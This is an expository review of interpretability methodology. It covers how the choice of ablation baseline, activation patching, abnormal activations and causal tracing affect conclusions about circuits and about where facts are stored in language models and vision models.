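| Zero | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Mean over general text | Mostly removed | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Mean over prompts with three different names | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Mean over the task's own prompts | Kept | Kept | Removed |

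A description of mean ablation is therefore incomplete unless it names the reference distribution. In the blog post, Miller and colleagues recommended zero ablation for finding a circuit that includes the mechanism that makes the model output a name. A commenter pointed out that means over general web text should work just as well, and they agreed. Such means may be preferable because they preserve the constants that later layers rely on.

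### A model with a known algorithm

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2 small, so Miller and colleagues also examined tiny transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a network's weights. One of them, X-Proportion, takes a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

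The model has two layers, each with one attention head and an MLP, but the program uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's head. One edge runs directly from the input to that head, which uses only the code that identifies each token's position from it.

Position codes are the same for every list, so the third token gets the same code whether it is an x or a z. If a researcher ablates the edge by resampling from another list, the head still receives the same position information and the output doesn't change, so the edge is not part of the circuit. If the researcher uses zeros instead, the head loses that information and the model fails, so the edge is part of the circuit. Both conclusions are correct, and they differ even though the researcher knows every step of the algorithm.

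This explained a puzzling earlier result. Conmy and colleagues had used X-Proportion and a second compiled model, which reverses lists, to test three methods that search for circuits automatically:

- ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) works backwards from the output, ablating one edge at a time. It removes an edge for good if the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a set threshold.
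- Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn which nodes it can ablate without changing the output much.
- Head Importance Score for Pruning ranks nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their effect.

The results were fairly weak when the methods used resampled activations. With zero ablation, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. Miller and colleagues traced the difference to the reference list of edges, which contained the edges the model needs under zero ablation. When they replaced it with the edges needed under resample ablation, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

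They had also changed Subnetwork Probing and Head Importance Score to ablate edges instead of nodes. The original versions included every edge between two important nodes, even edges that did nothing. The mismatch in replacement values therefore explains ACDC's failure, but only part of the other two methods' failures.

Conmy and colleagues had encountered the position problem themselves. Their search missed every part of the circuit that depends only on position, so they randomized the position codes in their corrupted inputs. This changes the reference distribution so that positions vary between inputs, and resampling then removes position information as well.

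### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

The choice of ablation changes the results of searches in trained models too. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC twice on the docstring task with the same threshold. With corrupted activations, it kept 98 edges, and the circuit's KL divergence from the full model was 0.67. With zeros, it kept 177 edges, and the divergence was 3.35. On another task, continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, zeros generally gave better circuits. Conmy and colleagues weren't sure why, but suggested that zeros might disrupt components that normally work against the right answer.

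A circuit found with one ablation can also fail completely under another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, then scores the resulting circuits by replacing the activations on ablated edges with corrupted ones. Under mean ablation, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that still scored well after the change generally kept most of the model's edges, which suggests that the choice of replacement matters more when more edges are ablated.

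Results from ablating a few heads can be much more stable. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads responsible reduced accuracy on this task to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the ablation used zeros, means or activations chosen for each prompt.

Different circuits don't necessarily implement different algorithms, although Miller and colleagues warn that a different methodology might have led researchers to a different circuit "and, therefore, a different underlying algorithm". Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits differed, but edges found only with rare words also helped with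 common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with equally common words produced different circuits that did the same job.

The same caution applies to circuits found with different ablations, although Makou and colleagues didn't compare those. Several sets of edges may be equally good, and a small change in the search procedure can change which one it finds. Finding out whether two circuits work differently requires testing each under the other's conditions, because comparing their lists of edges can't settle the question.

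The differences between the circuits showed up only when edges were tested. Keeping every outgoing edge from each component in a circuit gave accuracy up to 85 percentage points higher than keeping only the edges ACDC had selected. The extra edges made quite different circuits look equally complete.

### Is there a correct ablation?

Miller and colleagues conclude that prompts alone don't determine a circuit, because the ablation partly defines the task. They think a circuit described as a set of edges at particular token positions should be tested that way, but they see no generally correct choice between replacing activations with their means and replacing them with resampled ones.

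Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation is the right method for measuring the best performance the model could have achieved on the task without a given component, because no other replacement that is independent of the input does less damage.

These positions are more compatible than they appear. Li and Janson ask about performance on a chosen set of prompts, and a fitted constant can supply the fact that a name comes next only if this is true of every prompt. The researcher still has to decide what belongs to the task, and does so by choosing the prompts.

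Their question also leaves some of the six choices open. For example, optimal ablation can use a separate constant for each token position or a single constant for all positions. In X-Proportion, separate constants could reproduce the position codes exactly, so the edge from the input to the head would seem unnecessary. With a single constant, the head couldn't distinguish positions, so the edge would seem essential.

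Researchers disagree about how to interpret the extra damage from resampling. Li and Janson searched for indirect object circuits under several ablations. At 1,000 edges, the loss with optimal constants was 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled activations. They attribute the difference to spoofing. They also point out that under optimal ablation, the circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand was fairly close to the best circuit of its size, which had 29% lower loss. Under the other methods, searches found smaller circuits with 84–85% lower loss than the manual circuit.

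Li and Janson take this as support for optimal ablation, since the manual circuit came from a careful study of the model. But that assumes the manual circuit is roughly right, and its score of nearly 150% under edge ablation is a reason to doubt that. Fitted constants might also make up for missing parts of a circuit, which would bring a flawed circuit closer to the best one.

*Causal scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues the opposite. It recommends resampling to test the claim that a component doesn't matter, because if the claim is true, the component's activation on any other input should work just as well. In one of its examples, a model normally uses modules 1 and 2 but has learned to use module 3 whenever module 2 outputs zero. Setting module 2 to zero hurts performance almost not at all, which makes the module seem irrelevant, but resampling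 its output hurts performance considerably because the model still relies on that output.

Both results are right. Li and Janson want to know how well the model could do without module 2, and it could do almost as well. But the model does use module 2 in normal operation, which matters to someone tracing the actual computation.

In the comments on the blog post, one reader asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as a cheap substitute for resampling. Miller and colleagues replied that a single resample costs no more than a mean and biases the model towards one particular wrong output. The reader then explained that the ideal would be to average the model's output over many resamples. If y stands for the replaced activations and f(x, y) for the output, the three options are:

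- Mean ablation: f(x, E[y])
- One resample: f(x, y)
- The average over many resamples: E[f(x, y)]

If f is linear in y, all three agree on average. Otherwise, using a mean can give a different result from averaging over resamples, which takes many runs for each prompt. More runs wouldn't have removed the bias in the sports circuit, however, because the researchers paired every prompt with a corrupted one that named an athlete from another sport.

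*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation but acknowledges that causal scrubbing is a stronger test. In early experiments, even one of the conditions for causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy. Activation patching was easier to score well on, but the researchers found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

A circuit search can also exploit fixed replacement values. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, one researcher argued that when a search can set many nodes to zero or to their means, it can choose nodes that matter but whose removal happens to cancel out. A very small circuit can then produce the right answers without reflecting how the model gets them. The commenter suggested ablating components randomly and only partially, so that the search can't rely on exact cancellation.

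## Is the damage caused by lost information or by abnormal activations?

Some of the harm that Li and Janson call spoofing comes from abnormal activations. Training adapts each layer of a network only to the activations that earlier layers produce, so it does not constrain how a layer responds to other activations introduced by an intervention.

A chart of effects by component can't show whether lost information or abnormal activations caused the damage. Suppose a layer breaks down whenever its input shifts by more than a fifth. Ablating the component that writes most strongly just before that layer will ruin the output, and a researcher may conclude that the component holds the capability. A patch can also mislead if it restores the right answer by activating a part of the network that is idle on ordinary inputs, which makes the patched component look sufficient.

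### Real activations can mix into an unreal one

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that resampling and patching often produce abnormal activations, even though both methods use activations that the network computed. This happens because copying only some coordinates can create a vector outside the natural range.

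Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one natural activation is at (r, 0) and another at (0, r), both on the edge. A researcher who copies the first neuron's value from the first activation into the second gets (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

so it lies well outside the disc. Each neuron has a value that it takes in normal operation, but the two values never occur together.

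Most swaps are less extreme. If the activations fill the disc evenly and the pairs are random, about 9.5% of swaps (exactly 1/2 − 4/π²) land outside it, so a sweep over many prompts will include some that do.

Grant and colleagues extend the result to any number of neurons. If every possible swap stayed inside the natural region, a researcher could build any combination of the values that each neuron naturally takes, one swap at a time, so the region would have to contain all of those combinations. A convex region (one without dents or holes) does so only if it is a box with its sides parallel to the neuron axes, which rules out a ball, an ellipse or a tilted box. Patching individual neurons is therefore fully safe only if the range of each neuron doesn't depend on the others.

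Copying a whole vector avoids this problem at the patched site, because the network produced that vector. But the other token positions still hold activations from a different prompt, and later layers combine them all.

### Three methods, measured

Grant and colleagues then measured how far three common methods move activations in language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two average activations, for instance to change which of two objects the model associates with a person. They tested it on 100 contexts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
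- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. The researchers compared 2,000 reconstructions with natural activations in the same model.
- Boundless DAS (distributed alignment search) learns a rotation of the activation space and swaps some of the rotated coordinates between prompts. They compared 1,000 altered vectors with natural ones in a 7-billion-parameter model.

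Grant and colleagues compared the altered and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to form the other. The baseline came from the natural activations that the altered ones were meant to imitate. All three methods produced distances above this baseline, including mean-difference patching, which alters activations along just one direction. Even with high accuracy, these methods can change the model's answer as intended and still produce abnormal activations. Grant and colleagues don't conclude that earlier findings made with these methods are wrong, because abnormal activations don't always have an effect.

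### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations "divergence." It is harmless if it doesn't change the output of later layers. For example, if the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and v is a shift for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, however large v is. The same can hold for all the later layers together: if their output depends only on whether some quantity is positive or negative, changing only its size doesn't change the answer.

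Divergence is pernicious if it activates a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind but affects the output under the intervention. Grant and colleagues construct a small network to show this. Three units take a vector of four numbers as input, and the network classifies it as A if the units' outputs sum to more than zero. Each class has two natural inputs. To change an input from B to A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

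| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention works on both B inputs. With B₂, it activates unit 1, which A₁ also activates. With B₁, it works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates, so its success there is no evidence of how the network normally recognizes A. The output alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

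As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest blend of natural class-A activations. In this example, the switch to A then disappears, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the original effect. But the safeguard can't separate the two cases, because it moves both altered inputs to the average of A₁ and A₂, where the total is 0, so the intervention on B₂ fails as well. This network doesn't classify the average of two natural A activations as A, so projecting onto averages can erase legitimate effects.

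A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a class C and a context signal to the network. Natural inputs produce C only when the signal is above 1, but with unit 3 active, a signal above 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only signals below 0.75 would see class A every time.

Whether a divergence matters also depends on the claim. An effect carried by an unusual pathway may still show which directions can control the output, but it undermines a claim about where the network normally computes the answer.

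### Can researchers detect the pernicious kind?

One precaution is to keep altered activations close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to Boundless DAS for divergence from natural activations. As long as the penalty was small, it reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In an artificial classification task, less divergence was also associated with better performance on classes left out of the method's training.

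Other methods try to follow the shape of the natural activations. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares steering a model's activations in a straight line with steering them along the curve on which they lie, and finds that the straight path produces predictions further from the intended ones. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images, on activations so that it can move steered activations back towards natural ones.

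Keeping activations close to the network's usual states reduces the risk of triggering a hidden pathway but doesn't remove it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from those states identifies the pernicious cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the network outside its usual states. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". After each successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched off the planted pathways. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

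They ran about 1.4 million interventions and compared several detectors, including these:

- The distance from the altered activation to the nearest natural one.
- A test proposed by Grant and colleagues, which isolates the abnormal part of an activation, adds it to other natural activations and checks whether the output changes.
- A clamping test on later layers. It reruns the model with every later MLP neuron forced into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears.
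- The clamping test with an extra step, which first moves each later layer's activations towards similar natural ones.

The table gives each detector's score on successful interventions. The score is the probability that the detector rates a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover all models and both tasks.

| Detector | Some neurons leave their normal range | Only the combination is abnormal |
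|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Test by Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving towards natural activations, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, so using distance to tell the two apart was often worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small, ordinary-looking changes alter the decision, while genuine successes often needed larger changes.

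Clamping worked well when individual neurons left their normal range, but this is close to what the test is designed to detect. The last column is more informative because it covers cases like the disc, where each coordinate has a normal value and only the combination is abnormal. No detector handled these cases reliably, and on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B none was clearly better than chance.

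Planting pathways tests what a detector can find but doesn't measure how common such pathways are, so Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the unmodified models. Among the successes of four standard kinds of intervention, at most 0.8% depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range, and none did for full activation patches. The exception was a version of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B that was restricted to avoid the directions where the relevant information mainly lies. On the "is" or "are" task, about 30% of its few successes depended on such neurons.

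These low rates are reassuring only about neurons outside their range. When Liu and Chen ran the same check on models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that involved such neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that involved only abnormal combinations of activations. Clamping can also overstate the problem, because later layers may react to the clamping itself.

### The same disturbance without the content

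Mean ablation removes information, but it also shifts the residual stream at one point in the network. The network may be fragile at that point regardless of what the component computes, so the damage may come from the shift rather than from the lost information.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separated the two by comparing each ablation with a disturbance of equal size. MambaVision is an image classifier whose blocks are of two types, attention and Mamba, an alternative that processes image patches in sequence. If a block outputs x and its average output is x̄, mean ablation adds the following to the stream:

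Δ = x̄ − x

For the comparison, which they call a size-matched null, Kousar and Zia shuffled the channels (coordinates) of Δ and added the result to the block's intact output. This disturbance has the same length as Δ and enters at the same place, but its direction is unrelated to what the block computed. They define the content effect as accuracy under the shuffled disturbance minus accuracy under the real ablation. A positive value means that removing the block's output did more harm than adding the shuffled disturbance.

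The experiment covered every block and used all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, with ten shuffles per block. In MambaVision-T, the smallest of three versions, the average content effect over 12 blocks was −0.016 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Ranking the blocks by the effect of the shuffled disturbances also gave much the same order as ranking them by the effect of the real ablations (a rank correlation of 0.83).

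To check that the test doesn't always give this result, Kousar and Zia ran it on two classifiers that use only attention. In the second layer of DeiT-Small, the real ablation lowered accuracy by 9.7 points and the shuffled one by 5.4, a content effect of 4.2 points. In Swin-T, the content effect reached 1.0.

| Model | Average damage per block (points) | Average content effect | Largest content effect, either sign | Content share |
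|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.016 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.010 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.037 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.071 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.108 | 8.75 | 0.91 |

The averages make the models look more alike than they are. DeiT-Small's average is close to zero because large effects in opposite directions cancel. In its first layer, the shuffled disturbance caused a loss of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Shuffling can move large values into channels that normally hold small ones, which may be more damaging than the ablation it is supposed to match.

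Kousar and Zia checked whether this distorted the MambaVision result. They flipped the signs of randomly chosen channels, which keeps every value in its own channel, and got almost the same average, −0.005. The blocks ranked nearly the same under resample ablation as under mean ablation (a correlation of 0.96), but resample ablation did slightly more damage. This is consistent with resampling changing the activations more, since the difference between two random activations is typically about √2 times as large as one activation's deviation from the mean.

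The main caveat is that ablating a single block in MambaVision does very little damage. If the damage is only 0.1 points, the content effect can hardly be 1 point. The content share in the table corrects for this by dividing the typical content effect by the typical damage. It is 0 if the shuffled disturbances reproduce all the damage and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage. By this measure, MambaVision-T is comparable to Swin-T, and only DeiT-Small stands out. MambaVision differs mainly in how well it withstands the loss of any one block.

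The test still changes how to read a ranking of blocks. Ablating the first attention block in the third stage of MambaVision-T lowers performance by 1.13 points, more than ablating any other block, so it would rank as the most important block in a standard analysis. But the shuffled disturbance there lowers performance by 1.29 points. That block also receives the largest disturbance, about 30% of the length of the residual stream. The damage depends on the position of the disturbance as well as its size. Ablating either of two other blocks disturbs the stream by about 19%, but one ablation lowers performance by 0.58 points and the other by 0.08.

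The two interventions could do equal damage for different reasons. The shuffled disturbance leaves the block's real output in the stream and adds noise, while mean ablation removes the part of the output that varies between images. A block could therefore lose 0.3 points from noise under the first and 0.3 from missing information under the second. The similar ranking across blocks makes a string of such coincidences less likely, but the null can't rule it out. The null does show that the size of the damage alone is not evidence that a particular block's content matters.

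What the blocks compute matters much more when whole groups of them are removed. Removing all six Mamba blocks of MambaVision-T reduced performance by 3.9 points, and removing all six attention blocks reduced it by 20.6. Across the three versions of the model, the drop from removing every block of one type was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single-block effects. When shuffled disturbances were added to the same groups, the drop was only 1.4 to 2.5 times the sum of their individual effects, even when Kousar and Zia used the same shuffle for every block in a stage so that the disturbances could still reinforce each other. The extra damage from removing whole groups therefore depends on what the blocks compute, which the single-block ablations mostly didn't reveal. The larger drop from removing attention doesn't show that attention matters more than Mamba, because the attention blocks always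 come later in each stage.

### Does staying in the normal range settle the matter?

Some researchers reply that their interventions are too mild to produce abnormal activations, and a few have checked. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how Google's open model Gemma 3 27B states its confidence in an answer to a trivia question. They concluded that the model stores its confidence at the line break right after the answer and retrieves it when it has to report a confidence level.

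To test for abnormal activations, they compared each altered activation with the original in two ways. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and the norm ratio is 1 when they have the same length. Natural variation between 3,000 trials provided the reference. At the line break in layer 25, where the effects were near their peak, the results were:

| Intervention | Cosine similarity | Norm ratio |
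|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Patching | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| Steering, strength 2 | 0.999 | 0.96–1.04 |
| Steering, strength 5 | 0.992–0.994 | 0.91–1.10 |
| Middle 90% of natural pairs | 0.998–1.000 | 0.90–1.10 |

Mean ablation, patching and the weaker steering all produce activations well within the natural range. The stronger steering produces activations of normal length, but their cosine similarities are lower than those of at least 95% of natural pairs. Kumaran and colleagues describe these, too, as well within the natural range.

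As a control, they also repeated the interventions at the token after the line break, where the activations moved by a similar amount. After they corrupted the answer, patching the line break restored 24.3% of the model's original confidence, but patching the next token restored none.

A check like this can rule out gross abnormality, such as a vector of a size the model never produces. The control also makes it unlikely that every disturbance of this size would change the reported confidence, wherever it occurs in the prompt. But it can't show that both positions are equally sensitive. In MambaVision, disturbances of equal size did very different amounts of damage in different places.

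The check also doesn't show that the altered activation points in a natural direction. A cosine similarity of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of 3.6 degrees, so a vector can shift by 6% of its length in any perpendicular direction and still pass. Natural activations at this position differ by only a few degrees, so all the differences between trials fit within the same small range of angles. A shift along a direction the model never uses would pass as easily as a shift along one that carries confidence. The check covers only the altered position, so it can't detect an unnatural combination with the rest of the prompt.

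A vector can be typical of a model's activations even if no text could produce it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions, a steered activation has zero probability of exactly matching one that a real prompt could produce. Prompts form a countable set, so their activations do too, and adding a steering vector in a continuous space almost never lands on one of them. This doesn't mean that steering does harm, because a steered activation can be very close to a natural one and have practically the same effect.

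An experiment by Kumaran and colleagues gives better evidence than the range check. They replaced the whole activation at the line break with one from a donor trial, in which the model had reported either similar or opposite confidence. Both kinds of replacement were real activations from a different question, so both should disrupt the model about equally. Opposite-confidence replacements moved the reported confidence towards that of the donor trial, by more than any change the similar-confidence replacements caused. General disruption is a poor explanation for this difference, because the shift depended on the information the replacement carried.

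## How well did the claim that facts sit in middle layers survive other methods?

In 2022, researchers used causal tracing to argue that GPT models recall facts in their middle MLP layers while processing the last token of the subject's name. They deliberately made activations abnormal by corrupting the subject with random noise, then restored several layers at once and measured the probability of the right answer. Other researchers have since changed all three choices, and some parts of the claim have held up much better than others.

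### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from the same family as GPT-2 small. They collected 1,000 statements that the model completes correctly. For example, it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

Causal tracing is a form of denoising. In the corrupted run, Meng and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the subject's token embeddings, the vectors that first encode "The Space Needle" in the residual stream. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. They then restore some clean activations and record how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

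The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at a single layer and token helped most at the end of the prompt in the last layers, unsurprisingly, and at the last token of the subject, where recovery peaked at 8.7 percentage points in layer 15. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

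The MLP and attention figures come from windows of ten consecutive layers. Restoring one layer's MLP had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten at once and plotted the result at the middle of the window.

They also restored the residual stream at the subject's last token while holding the MLPs there in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, so the clean information had to pass through later MLPs. Holding the attention layers in their corrupted state made no such difference.

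From this they proposed that middle MLPs take in an encoding of the subject and add memorized properties to the residual stream, where these accumulate over several layers until attention copies them to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. They also reported exceptions to the last-token rule, such as "Mitsubishi Electric", where "Mitsubishi" mattered and "Electric" didn't.

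The middle-layer pattern persisted in models with up to 20 billion parameters and with other kinds of noise, but none of these checks replaced the noise with a real subject.

### Noise or another subject

Zhang and Nanda tested swapping the subject instead of adding noise. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts of equal length, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and used each prompt as the corrupted version of the other. They then restored five MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. They found a clear peak around layer 16 at the subject's last token when they used noise, but it was barely noticeable when they swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was 2 to 5 times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

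One possible reason is that noise, like zero ablation, removes more information than a matched prompt does. Noise can hide even the fact that the subject is a landmark, so the restored layers have more to recover.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also disrupts the model's internal mechanisms. Their evidence comes from the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, where they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name. On clean prompts, the name mover heads placed 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Replacing the second mention with the other name preserved this pattern but switched the two names' roles. Under noise, attention to the correct name fell to 0.26, and the wrong name received 0.21.

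That drop is weak evidence by itself. Without a readable second mention, the model can't identify the repeated name, so it would probably divide its attention even if every mechanism worked. A second experiment is more informative. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of the "S-inhibition" heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The logit difference recovered to 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise, where 1 is full recovery. The name movers apparently couldn't use the restored signal properly after noise, perhaps because other corrupted information was still reaching them. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it concerns names in a smaller model, so it doesn't establish that noise did the same to factual recall in GPT-2 XL.

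They also state that they don't consider the original result illusory or overly inflated. Noise doesn't always produce the sharper peak. When they patched MLP layers in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on addition and subtraction problems, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to 4 times as sharp as noise did. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

Li and Janson also found that noise can understate the importance of one site and exaggerate that of another in the same model. They repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL but replaced the subject's embeddings with a fitted constant instead of adding noise. At the end of the prompt, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while the highest peak with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, which seem to matter little there, the average recovery was 1.7%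 with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

### Probability or logit difference

The choice of metric affects which token looks important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLPs across all layers, and divided the total for the subject's last token by the total for its middle tokens. A ratio above 1 favours the last token:

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
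|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues' combination of noise and probability favours the last token, but replacing probability with the logit difference favours the middle tokens.

Probability can exaggerate large effects because it isn't proportional to the logits. Suppose that, after corruption, the right answer trails its only competitor by 5 logits, which gives it a probability of 0.7%. A patch that recovers 2 logits raises the probability to 4.7%, and a patch that recovers 4 logits raises it to 26.9%. The second patch recovers twice as many logits but adds more than six times as much probability.

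Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. After a name swap on the indirect object task, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which put the lower cutoff at −0.027. One of the two heads known to oppose the right answer scored −0.022, so they missed it. They detected both heads with the logit difference, which has no lower limit. They advise against using probability mainly because it can miss such heads.

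### Ten layers or one

If each layer contributed independently, the effect of restoring several together would equal the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 XL with the original noise and metric. The peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

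The nonlinear relationship between probability and logits could account for part of the excess, but restoring layers together usually gave a peak at least 20% higher whichever metric Zhang and Nanda used. They suggest two other reasons. Restoring a whole window stops corrupted information from passing through the layers inside it, and several layers may together do something that none can do alone.

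A window also smooths the plot. One important layer in the middle of the network falls inside ten different ten-layer windows, so it would raise ten neighbouring points. A broad hump could therefore come from one decisive layer or from ten modest ones. In GPT-2 XL, the weak single-layer effects suggest ten modest ones.

### Does tracing show where to edit a fact?

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that turns a key k into a value v = Wk. The key is the MLP's neuron activations at the subject's last token. Gradient descent finds a new value v* that makes the model give a chosen false answer, and ROME then changes the matrix to

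Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v*. The matrix C, which summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, keeps the change to other memories small. The method worked well, which seemed to confirm that facts are stored in the layers that tracing had identified, but the formula does not require the old fact to have been in W. The new value only has to be strong enough to override whatever the other layers contribute.

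Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked the connection between tracing and editing fact by fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. Many facts had their largest tracing effect outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually change. They measured editing success with the rewrite score, which is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

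Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, because facts with a larger tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to rewrite there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

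These percentages are weaker evidence against causal tracing than they seem, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain came from an artificial task that forced the model to give the true answer despite a noised subject, as in causal tracing.

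Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows which activations carry a fact, but not where a change to the weights will alter the answer. Their suggested explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle MLPs are interchangeable, so the result weakens the case for using tracing to choose a layer more than it weakens the original hypothesis.

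Wang and Veitch (2025) also cast doubt on successful editing as evidence of location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, they tested it for truthfulness, using 16 attention heads that an earlier method had picked out of the 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model. The chosen heads clearly beat random ones with that method's simple edits, but random heads often did just as well when Wang and Veitch fitted the best possible edit for each set. Five of 24 heads drawn at random could each, when edited alone, make the model about as truthful as fine-tuning across all its attention layers did. Truthfulness isn't a stored fact, but the same doubt applies to ROME because its v* is also a fitted edit.

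Some later work supports a link between location and editing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues for a different kind of localization, which targets the MLPs that look up a fact, not the components that later extract it. Editing only the extraction components could leave the fact in the residual stream, where an adversary might find another way to extract it. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. But it compares only a few choices of layer and word, so it doesn't contradict the finding that tracing fails to predict the best layer for editing an individual fact.

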